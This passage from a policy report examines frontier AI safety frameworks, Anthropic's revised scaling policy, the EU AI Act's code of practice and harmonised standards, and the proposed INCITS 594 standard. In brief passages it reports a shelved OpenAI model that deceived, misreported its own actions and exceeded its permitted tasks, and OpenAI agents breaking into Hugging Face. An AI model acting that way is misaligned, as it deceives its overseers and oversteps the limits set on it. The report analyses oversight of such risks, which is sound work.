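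The developers give reasons for most of these changes, and the reasons sometimes conflict. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the April 2025 revision as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most, while Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) led with the removal of mass manipulation. Five months later, Google DeepMind's own list of severe risks included harmful manipulation. Anthropic left out protection against sophisticated insiders because it thought its main weapons threat was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to come from tricking the model than from stealing it. It added that few employees would be capable of stealing a model. Eleven months later, Google DeepMind moved toward more protection against insiders. Neither company had to convince anyone else that its view was right.

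Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its framework matters most, because it dropped the company's earlier commitment to keep the risk from its models at an acceptable level even if competitors did nothing. Anthropic now argues that keeping this commitment could make the world less safe. If a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen".

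Anthropic has replaced its old promise with commitments that depend on competitors. If it has clear evidence that no rival will soon have a highly capable model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model has contained the risk and its own protections are worse. Neither commitment applies if only some rivals are careful, which is probably the most likely situation. Anthropic also concedes that it will often not know which situation it is in.

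*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, cautiously supports Anthropic's change. It argues that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company would not follow in practice. It welcomes the new reports, though these still depend largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose, and raises the concern that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The argument for honesty is good, but it also means that the 2023 idea of a forcing function failed, because it works only while the company believes it might really have to stop.

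### A threshold that Anthropic says it has met

The same policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic treats it as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also counts the threshold as met if AI capabilities are advancing, or Anthropic expects them to advance, by two normal years' progress in one year, and automation plausibly explains much of the speedup. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain from more computing power and better algorithms together, two years' progress is an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

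This definition has proved hard to make precise. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it meant the rate of progress, not the productivity of researchers. In July it decided that AI speeding up part of the work would not count if other factors kept the overall rate steady or slowing. That was arguably a narrower test, but Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company disclosed on 10 November, in a filing for its share sale, that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

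A day earlier, Anthropic had published its assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. The policy requires Anthropic to obtain an outside review when a risk report has significant redactions and covers a model that crosses this threshold, or whenever the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. The first condition does not clearly apply if the company has met the threshold but none of its models has.

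Some outside evidence came from METR, which in the same month finished a study of Anthropic's pace. Anthropic provided unreleased benchmark scores and interviews with its researchers for the study. METR found that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that METR reached its conclusions with complete independence. He accepted that Anthropic's heavy redactions made the work harder for others to check, but said the details would help competitors go faster too.

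Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. It has promised to do ambitious security research, keep full logs of its critical AI development, test its models' behaviour systematically, and produce risk reports with at least one outside reviewer. The company did postpone the first main stage of training for its next generation of models from November 2026 to January 2027. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, called this a precaution that no incident or specific concern had prompted, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*. The delay was voluntary, and it may have done more for safety than anything the policy required.

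### How good the frameworks are

METR's comparison is the broadest evidence on what the frameworks contain. METR's researchers checked all twelve policies for nine elements and quoted passages as evidence. Every policy had safeguards for deployment, some form of accountability and a way to update the policy. Eleven covered the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Nine set capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development.

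Only seven of the twelve companies committed to tests that draw out a model's full abilities. This gap is serious because the other safety measures depend on the test result. A developer that tests carelessly can sincerely conclude that its model is below the threshold, and then its framework requires no safeguards. All twelve companies kept the right to rewrite their rules.

In its count, METR recorded whether each element was present but not how strong it was, so a vague condition for halting counted the same as a precise one. METR also helped invent this type of policy, so it has some stake in the format. The comparison used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which predates the rewrite, so its description of when Anthropic would halt is out of date.

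The frameworks look much weaker than the practice of older industries. Ziosi and colleagues pointed out that regulators in aviation and nuclear power state the risk they will tolerate as a probability, which the aircraft or plant has to meet. OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize" and Anthropic's "strong argument" set no numerical limit. Developers defend this by saying the science is not ready. Anthropic dropped a fixed safety margin from its tests in 2024 because it could not predict confidently how large the margin should be. That is a fair reason to avoid false precision, but it lets the company making the argument decide what "strong" means.

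*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April 2026 version, welcomed the tighter security and a new set of capability levels for tracking models. It called the new governance section thin and found that the framework still relied on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. Anthropic's written commitments go further. Its reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and they may publish criticism as long as they leave out confidential details. Anthropic also commissions a yearly outside check, but only of whether it followed its procedures. A separate group of would-be auditors wants to assess whether the judgements were right, which is harder.

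### The model that OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, did not always report its actions accurately, and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to perform. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI confirmed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had held the model back.

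One reading is that self-restraint worked. OpenAI gave up a launch just before its annual developer conference, though no regulator had ordered it to. The reasons it gave were specific and unflattering, which makes them less likely to be a cover story. The company had also raised its requirements in August, after the Hugging Face break-in, and it applied the stricter ones here to a product it wanted to sell.

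The other reading is that outsiders have only OpenAI's word for it. Jain told the Journal that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, but the report did not identify them, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. OpenAI had a standard for the model, but without the tests, scores and pass mark, the public cannot tell how far the model fell short or whether an earlier model would also have failed. The Preparedness Framework tracks three abilities, which are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but not dishonesty or overstepping.

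Both readings fit the known facts, and the first is probably right about this decision, but it is weaker evidence about the next one. OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on the market, less than four weeks old, so shelving its successor meant giving up an improvement but not its competitive position. It also planned to keep the same base model for later versions, as Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* noted, and to train the problems out. A harder test would be a model that a company needs to keep up with a competitor. For that case, Anthropic has withdrawn its unconditional promise and OpenAI has reserved the right to adjust its requirements.

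Outsiders can see when a developer cancels a release, but if it passed a model that should have failed, they would learn of it only through a leak, an accident or a later admission. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has asked a state court to bar OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight, and has invited Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to join the request.

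## The European Union: a code drafted under the regulator and standards delegated to CEN and CENELEC

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024. It states companies' duties in general terms and leaves much of the detail to other documents. For general-purpose models, the detail comes from a code of practice, which outside experts drafted under the European Commission's AI Office. For the products that the Act calls high-risk AI systems, the detail should come from harmonised standards. The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardization (CENELEC), both private organisations, write these standards at the Commission's request.

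The harmonised standards mostly concern high-risk systems rather than frontier models. These systems include software that screens job applicants, helps decide who receives public benefits or checks people at a border, and AI that serves as a safety part in some regulated products. A frontier developer comes under these rules only if it sells such a system. The standards still matter for frontier AI because they are Europe's fullest attempt to delegate AI rules to standards committees, and the Commission may later turn to those committees for frontier models. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* describes the code as a bridge until harmonised standards for general-purpose models exist.

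| | Code of practice | Harmonised standards |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | General-purpose models, with a safety chapter for the most capable | High-risk AI systems |
| Who writes it | Experts whom the AI Office chose | Committees of CEN and CENELEC |
| Who approves it | The Commission, with a board of member states | National standards bodies, then the Commission |
| What a company gains by following it | A recognised way to demonstrate compliance | A presumption of conformity, which the authorities have to disprove |
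| When the duties begin | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | December 2027 or August 2028 |

### Thirteen experts and three drafts

The AI Office started the drafting in the autumn of 2024 and chose 13 independent experts to lead four working groups. Nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities, civil-society groups and the creative industries took part. Yoshua Bengio led the group on technical safeguards. Matthias Samwald of the Medical University of Vienna led the group on risk assessment, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, led the group on company governance. These three groups wrote the chapter on safety and security. Their vice-chairs included Markus Anderljung of GovAI and Marta Ziosi, who led the paper *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. The experts took their basic design from the frameworks that developers had already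 published.

Model developers also had separate workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that tracks corporate lobbying, criticised this as privileged access. When the final text came out, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said that AI stakeholders had helped to design the code and that it was "aligned with their needs", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*.

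The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text on 10 July 2025. The safety chapter shrank from 16 commitments in the third draft to 10 in the final version, which left more to developers on several points.

The first draft of the code included large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that developers would have to assess. Civil-society groups protested when the third draft moved it, along with other threats to fundamental rights, to a list of risks that developers could choose to consider. Under the final text, developers must look for such threats but decide whether any is serious enough to count as systemic. Only four risks must be assessed by every signatory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

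The security requirements also changed. The third draft set a minimum level of protection against model theft, using a scale from the research organisation RAND. In the final text, each developer sets its own security goal, which must cover insiders. Anthropic signed about two months after it had left sophisticated insiders out of its own main security standard, so the AI Office has good reason to ask how the company reconciles the two.

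Outside testing caused one of the sharpest disputes during the drafting. Google and Meta argued that compulsory testing by third parties went further than the Act, while civil-society groups wanted independent testers to examine the most capable models before release. The final text requires a developer to bring in qualified independent evaluators unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or the developer has searched properly and found nobody qualified.

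Signatories also have to send the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model the chapter covers. They must report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, and serious cybersecurity breaches within five days. The AI Office therefore receives material that developers' own policies might let them keep private.

### What a signature is worth

The European Commission lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. No Chinese developer is on the list. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025) and objected to the rest, especially the copyright rules. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Among the leading American developers,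 only Meta did not sign the safety chapter, so copyright divided them at least as much as safety did.

The Act's duties apply to Meta and xAI whether or not they sign the code. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, companies that don't sign have to demonstrate compliance by other means, while signatories can expect "increased trust" from the Commission. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories also expected lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. If that happens, signing will mainly affect how the Act is enforced and have little effect on what it requires.

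According to a recital of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption of conformity. If they did create one, the authorities would have to disprove it. Without it, the AI Office can still accept a developer's adherence to the code as a sign of compliance, but it has more freedom to conclude that the developer has not done enough.

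The original Act allowed the Commission to approve a code through an implementing act, a binding measure that would have made the code generally valid across the Union. A complainant asked why the Commission had not done so, and in February 2026 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, opened an inquiry that covered this question, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies* (2026). Five months later the Omnibus removed the power, on the grounds that documents with so little legal effect did not need such approval. Removing it kept the code easy to revise and ensured that no signatory could use the code as protection against the regulator.

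### The AI Office's first questions

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but the Commission could not punish a breach until 2 August 2026. Since then the AI Office has been able to demand documents, get access to models to evaluate them and order developers to reduce risks. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

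The powers took effect just after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI notified the EU of the break-in under the Act, according to Euractiv. At the end of July, the European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained that Europe had been silent about the incident. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August.

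One set of requests concerned safety and security, including outside evaluation of models and how developers monitor them after release. According to the Polish broadcaster TVN24, Virkkunen told reporters that these requests went to about ten companies with the most advanced models, and that the AI Office had questioned OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese firms, among others. The other set concerned copyright and training data. Each request must include a warning about fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself.

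Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, contrasts the requests with the very cooperative supervision of the previous year. The AI Office's staffing may matter more than its tone. According to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, the Office had 145 staff in July, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team. The Commission has proposed another 38 staff, subject to the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research group that had called for firm use of the powers, told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. The Office chose about ten companies for its safety questions, which is close to her advice. Touzet also expects the first three to six months to set the tone for years. Those months fall during a dispute in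 which President Trump has threatened retaliation over an €890 million European fine against Google under a different law.

The AI Office has also begun to decide who may test a model. In July 2026 it showed experts from 19 organisations a proposal for scoring external evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, says that evaluators should know the field of risk, have the skills to test for it, and be free of the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The Office presents this as its current view, which may change. Because the code excuses a developer that cannot find a qualified evaluator, very strict criteria that few organisations meet would let more developers use the exception, while lax criteria would make the tests less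 informative.

### How a committee comes to write part of the law

The second route follows a pattern the EU adopted for ordinary products in 1985. Legislators write "essential requirements" into a law, and standards bodies supply the technical detail. The Commission begins by sending the standards bodies a formal request. It sent the request for AI standards, M/593, in 2023, before legislators had finished the Act, and replaced it with an amended version, M/613, in 2025. The request covers ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity and the procedure for assessing conformity.

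CEN and CENELEC gave the work to a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, which they had set up in June 2021. National standards bodies appoint its experts. Working groups draft a text and try to reach consensus. CEN and CENELEC then open a public enquiry, in which the national bodies vote and anyone with an interest can comment. A formal vote normally follows. The Commission then checks the published standard against the Act. If the standard passes, the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, which gives companies that follow it the presumption of conformity.

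The Commission has more influence over this process than its description as private, consensus-based work suggests. It chooses the subjects of the standards, and seven of its officials, five of them from the AI Office's compliance unit, are registered as observers and advisers in JTC 21. They do not vote or draft. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found problems with the level of technical detail, the structure and the way the standards fitted together. The Commission also rejected ISO/IEC 42001 as a way to meet the Act's rules on quality management, because that standard's concept of risk differs from the Act's. After a standard is cited, member states and the European Parliament can still object, and the Commission can withdraw the citation. If the committee fails to produce the standards, the Act allows the Commission to write "common specifications" itself.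 The Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had no plan to write any, though it might issue guidance and would reconsider if it judged the finished standards inadequate.

CEN and CENELEC delivered the drafts late, missing the April 2025 date first set in the request and then August 2025 as well. Adam Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, blames the number and difficulty of the subjects, limited resources, and the effort of reaching consensus in one of the largest and most varied committees in European standardisation. The Commission had also asked for standards in areas where no established practice existed. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) argue that AI is hard to standardise partly because its behaviour varies from one run to the next, it depends on data, and methods for evaluating it are immature. Delays are common in older fields too. Smith notes that the revision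 of a European cement standard had been going on for more than ten years.

### The shortcut of October 2025

In mid-October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC agreed on a package of exceptional measures to have the key standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. They asked JTC 21 to set up a small group of experts already active in the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive the texts "for information and final comments". The boards also agreed that CEN and CENELEC would publish a draft without a formal vote if it won enough support in the public enquiry.

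Critics objected to the package on two main grounds. First, consensus lets a participant with a serious objection hold up a text until the others have dealt with it. Experts who see a draft only for final comments have much less power to do that, and the people most likely to lose this power are those who cannot attend often enough to join a small group of regulars. Second, skipping the formal vote delays corrections. A consumer organisation that finds a real fault during the enquiry must wait for the next version of the standard, while companies use the faulty one.

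CEN and CENELEC replied that they had consulted the organisations representing consumers, workers, small firms and environmental interests before making the decision. They said that the measure was temporary and met an urgent demand, that every draft would still go to its working group and to an open enquiry, and that JTC 21 would start on the next version immediately after publication. The public can therefore still comment, but the replies do not answer the objection that comments now have less effect because nobody has to resolve them before publication. The remaining safeguard is the Commission's own review, so the package moved some responsibility for quality from the committee to the regulator.

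The standards are still incomplete. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) relies on the committee's documents from January 2026, several of which were unfinished. World Commerce Review's *Europe's regulatory double bind* reports that by June the Commission had cited none of JTC 21's standards in the Official Journal. CEN and CENELEC aim to publish the standards by the end of 2026, but even a standard published on time gives companies no presumption of conformity until the Commission has reviewed and cited it.

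### Who sits on the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint about this process to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It argued that a few large companies dominated the writing of AI standards, and that the public could not check this because CEN and CENELEC do not publish the experts' affiliations or the minutes of their meetings. It asked the Commission to apply rules like those for its own expert groups, which would make affiliations and minutes public, balance membership better, and require consultants to name the clients they represent.

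The complaint relied on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the Commission must monitor their preparation in detail. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), about standards for toys, it found an overriding public interest in access to such standards. Corporate Europe Observatory argued that if standards are law, people should be able to see who writes them.

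The Commission disagreed, arguing that the ruling on access does not cover drafts, agendas or minutes because a draft standard has no legal effect until the Commission cites it. It also argued that disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards, and said that it did not know the experts' affiliations. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each person, and a code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's identity or affiliation. The Commission's legal position is coherent, but it weakens the Commission's assurance about balance, because a regulator that does not know whom the experts work for cannot easily tell whether one industry has too much influence.

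The Commission did have some evidence of balance. A task group on inclusiveness sent committee members a questionnaire in March 2025, and the results showed that civil-society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. But respondents classified themselves, and an "independent" may be a consultant whose clients are technology companies. The complainant wanted information about such ties. The figure is also weak evidence of who has time to write the drafts.

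Consumer, environmental, trade-union and small-business organisations have representatives who follow the committee. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The EU gives the four organisations a total of about €4.2 million a year for all their standards work, including AI. The Commission conceded that the length of the process and the cost of taking part still limit their participation. It defended the strong presence of industry by arguing that the work needs technical experts and that companies are the standards' main users. That argument is reasonable for a standard on record keeping but weaker for one on human oversight or discrimination, where the people a system rejects have as much at stake as the company that sells it.

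In April 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote that the court had not decided whether the public interest in disclosure extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She closed the case on 25 November without finding maladministration. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that its review of the finished standards was meaningful. She also encouraged it to press those bodies for more transparent procedures and suggested how. Her mandate covers EU institutions but not private bodies such as CEN and CENELEC, so the decision clears the Commission's supervision but does not settle whether the committee's membership is balanced. The experts' affiliations will remain undisclosed unless the standards bodies change their rules.

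### A law that waited for its standards

High-risk duties were originally due to begin on 2 August 2026, several months before the accelerated timetable could deliver the standards. Industry asked for more time. The German digital association Bitkom proposed a 24-month extension in *Creating Competitive AI Act Standards*. The European Digital SME Alliance's *Joint Letter* counted 15 published standards out of 45 and said that only eight of 27 member states had designated authorities to supervise the market. Its signatories argued that large companies could pay lawyers to handle the uncertainty, whereas small ones had no clear path to compliance without standards.

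The consumer organisation ANEC (2025) opposed postponement, arguing that standards are voluntary and not a precondition for legal duties, so companies could already apply the Act's principles. ANEC was right about the law, but the small firms had the better practical argument. Proving compliance without a standard is expensive, and a company cannot know whether a regulator will accept the proof.

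In November 2025, as part of its Digital Omnibus, the Commission proposed delaying the duties until a fixed period after it confirmed that standards and other support were available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. Parliament and the member states kept the two dates and dropped the link to availability. The regulation of 8 July 2026 starts the duties on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and border control, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. If the link had survived, slow committees could have delayed the duties until the final deadline. As things stand, companies will have to comply on these dates even if the standards are late again.

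The regulation gives two reasons for the delay: missing standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. World Commerce Review suggests that pressure also played a part, citing a Reuters report that the Commission made its proposal after resistance from large technology companies. The timing is suggestive, but the late standards and missing authorities would have caused trouble even without lobbying. Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) criticises the Omnibus for buying time without fixing the Act's deeper faults.

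The delay also has a lasting effect because it lets more products qualify for an exemption for those already on the market. If a company puts a hiring tool on the market in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version after the new requirements take effect, without meeting them, until it significantly changes the design.

### Do companies write the rules while the standards are missing?

The legal scholar Ignacio Cofone argues in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* (Just Security, June 2026) that the missing standards have already moved power to the companies. Legislators write requirements such as "accuracy" or "human oversight" in general language and expect standards to define them. Without those standards, a company has to decide what the words mean for its product, and it records its decision in its compliance documents. When something goes wrong, judges and regulators look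 for a benchmark and find only those documents, so the company's interpretation becomes the working meaning of the law. Sociologists of law call this kind of process legal endogeneity.

Cofone thinks the gap has a deeper cause than slow committees. Engineers who work on AI safety ask how systems fail and how to measure failure, while lawyers ask who is responsible and what process a person is owed. Few people can do both, so questions that require both kinds of expertise stay open. For example, the Act requires that high-risk systems be accurate and that humans can oversee them, but it gives no rule for cases where humans cannot effectively oversee the most accurate system. Cofone proposes that technical and legal staff draft provisions together and that research funders support frameworks both groups can use.

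He illustrates the danger with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority used a risk-scoring algorithm, wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud, and disproportionately targeted parents with immigrant backgrounds. No published standard set an acceptable error rate, so no outside benchmark forced a correction. The case supports his claim that missing benchmarks let harm accumulate. It is weaker support for the claim that a company's own documents become the standard, because the authority's practices ended in disgrace and did not define what Dutch law allowed. His example from American employment law supports the second claim better. Federal guidelines from 1978 on testing hiring methods for discrimination were written for paper tests, and companies that use AI in hiring now work out for themselves how to apply them.

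For Europe's high-risk systems, the argument describes a risk more than a fact. Because the Omnibus postponed the duties, no company yet has to certify a high-risk system under the Act, and no court has had a reason to treat a company's documents as the measure of compliance. CEN and CENELEC still have about a year to produce standards before the first duties begin. Meanwhile, companies are designing products and writing procedures, and some have experts on the committee. Cofone notes that industry participants have reasons to keep specifications loose.

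There is some evidence that people interpret the Act on their own. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) examined how people who publish models and other AI material on Hugging Face refer to the Act. A few claimed that it did not apply to them. In one case, the owner treated a computing-power figure as a threshold in the law, when it was an indicative figure from the Commission's non-binding guidelines. But an error on a web page binds nobody, and a regulator can correct it. Cofone's handover occurs only if a court or regulator adopts the company's reading, and Europe has no example of that yet.

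Frontier models have a detailed document, the code, so they offer a different test of Cofone's theory. He asks whether a regulator can use a rule to judge a company against "something other than the provider's own choices". Much of the code passes this test. The AI Office can check whether a developer reported a breach within five days, sent in its report or hired evaluators who meet the Office's criteria, and none of those depends on the developer's opinion. The safety chapter's central question, how much risk is acceptable, fails the test because the developer answers it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) concludes that both the code and the high-risk standards leave companies considerable discretion in how they comply.

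Cofone is therefore right about who holds the power but overstates the role of missing documents. Experts can finish a text on time and still leave the hardest decision to the developer, because nobody knows the right number or because the participants would not accept one. A published harmonised standard could do the same, and it might be harder to undo, since an authority would have to prove that a company which followed a vague standard had broken the law. Under the code, the AI Office can tell a developer that it accepts too much risk, and since August 2026 it can enforce that judgement with a fine. Whether it will do so depends largely on whether its staff can examine a frontier model well enough to defend a stricter limit.

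## Formal standards committees: INCITS, ISO/IEC, Appia and China's TC260

The AI Office could defend a stricter limit more easily if a recognised standards body had already set one. In June 2026 an American committee began recruiting for a project that may eventually set such a limit for frontier models. The committee is part of INCITS, the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards, which writes computing standards under the rules of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). ANSI is a private non-profit that accredits American standards writers and approves their finished texts as national standards.

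### How a committee makes a standard

| Stage | What happens under ANSI's rules | Where influence enters |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The standards body announces the project, explains the need for it and names the groups it would affect | Whoever proposes the project usually defines its scope |
| Working group | Volunteers write drafts and argue over them | Whoever supplies the first draft sets its structure and vocabulary |
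| Comment | The public usually has 30 to 60 days to comment | Organisations with specialist staff can send detailed replacement text |
| Ballot | Typically, most members must vote and two-thirds of those voting must approve | Members vote, while outsiders can only comment |
| Appeal | Anyone affected can complain that the committee broke its procedures, first to the standards body and then to ANSI | Objectors can delay a text, but ANSI does not judge its technical merits |

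Consensus here means substantial agreement. The committee must consider every objection and try to resolve it, but it can then outvote the objector.

In ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), countries vote instead of companies. A new project needs the support of two-thirds of the countries that vote, and several of them must promise to supply experts. The American and international systems connect at the start of a project. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that also writes standards under ANSI's rules, requires the sponsor to state in the opening notice whether it intends to take the finished standard to ISO or the IEC (NIST, 2025). INCITS's AI committee also prepares the American position on international AI standards, so a company with influence there has some say in how the United States votes on them.

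Employers, rather than standards bodies, pay the salaries and travel costs of the people who write standards, and often a membership fee as well. This favours organisations that expect to earn the money back. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists nine standards and industry bodies that the company participates in or helped to found, whereas a consumer group would struggle to send staff to two.

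The first draft matters because people find it easier to amend a text than to replace it. NIST has started to use this advantage in a pilot project for "zero drafts". NIST chooses a topic after consulting the public, publishes a concept paper, writes a draft, revises it in response to comments and then proposes it to a standards body. The first zero draft, on how to document AI models and datasets for the public, was open for comment until 16 September 2026, according to ANSI (2026). The pilot probably widens participation, because people who cannot attend a committee for two years can still send NIST a comment, but it also lets a government agency choose the starting point.

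A chair runs the meetings and judges when the members have reached consensus. Chairs are supposed to be neutral, whoever employs them. When ISO and the IEC set up their joint AI committee, SC 42, in 2017, ANSI took on the secretariat, and the first chair worked for the Chinese company Huawei. ANSI's main protection against a dominant group is a rule on balance. By custom, no interest group should hold more than a third of the votes on a safety-related standard, or a majority on any other kind. The rule does not limit how much of the text developers write.

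### From the Frontier Model Forum to INCITS 594

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an association for frontier developers, in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. In March 2025 the Forum announced an agreement to share safety information, and a month later it began a series of technical reports on safety frameworks, which brought its members' separate policies close to a common doctrine.

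The Frontier Model Forum's report on thresholds gave four features of the risks that suit safety frameworks. The model must add to the danger that existing tools already create, the harm must be very large (many casualties or tens of billions of dollars), there must be a credible route to it, and it must be so sudden or irreversible that a late response would fail. The Forum saw consensus emerging on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and models that act autonomously in dangerous ways. It did not list harmful manipulation, which the EU code requires every signatory of its safety chapter to assess.

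The Forum also distinguished two thresholds in its members' frameworks, one for a dangerous ability (Meta's example is PhD-level proficiency in biology) and one for the risk that remains after safeguards. For the second, the Forum could only collect its members' phrases. OpenAI's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, Amazon's must "appropriately mitigate" it and Microsoft's must "effectively reduce" it. A shared standard would be most useful for this second threshold, because the companies already agree roughly on what to look for but have no common measure of how much protection is enough.

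They also disagree about the baseline. A developer can compare its model with the world at a fixed date or with whatever its rivals have released. The Forum warned that a fixed baseline could handicap a developer whose competitors are less careful, while a moving one could allow "risk creep". Suppose each new model is 10 percent more dangerous than the best one available. No developer would look reckless, but after eight releases the danger would have more than doubled (1.1^8 ≈ 2.14). The Forum left the question open and suggested that shared practices across the industry might help settle it.

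The Forum also responded when NIST asked for advice on securing AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. According to the Technology Policy Institute's summary of the replies, *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), the Forum, Perplexity, Elastic and CrowdStrike argued that a developer cannot rely on a model to refuse malicious instructions. They said at least one control outside the model should apply a fixed rule whatever the model decides, as when a payment system blocks every transfer above a set amount. A committee could write this kind of technical requirement into a standard, and an auditor could check it.

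INCITS 594, "Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI", is the Forum's best opportunity so far to turn such positions into a formal standard. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), published on 16 June, invited companies, officials, academics and civil-society groups to take part. The standard is meant to cover every stage of risk management for the most advanced general-purpose systems. ANSI gave advanced cybersecurity and biological threats as examples of the risks.

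ANSI did not name the proposer, but it quoted two people in support of the project: Rohit Israni, who chairs the INCITS committee on AI, and Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director. Meserole also moderated a session on the subject at ANSI's summit in Denver on 29 July, with panellists from Microsoft, NIST and the University of California, Berkeley. The Forum is therefore the project's most visible backer and may well have proposed it, but the public evidence does not prove that it did.

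A call for participants comes near the beginning of the process, before a public comment period or a ballot. The discussion in Denver suggests that much of the design was still open six weeks later. According to ANSI's *Accelerating the Digital Economy* (2026), speakers considered how capability thresholds and threat modelling could substitute for accident data that does not yet exist, and how to check compliance when a system keeps changing. Both thresholds and threat models come from the developers' frameworks. The speakers came from companies, government, universities and industry associations, and none represented a consumer group or trade union. The speaker list is only a rough guide to who will sit on the committee, but consumer groups and unions will need to join soon if they want to influence the scope.

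Even if the committee approves the standard, companies can ignore it unless a law or contract refers to it. Laws or contracts probably will. California already requires large developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks, so an American standard for frontier AI would have an immediate use.

### Why a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit

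SC 42 wrote ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard that OpenAI, Anthropic and others advertise being certified to. An organisation that follows it decides which of its activities to cover, gives named people responsibility, assesses risks and effects on people outside the organisation, chooses controls, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. An annex lists 38 possible controls, and the organisation has to justify leaving any of them out.

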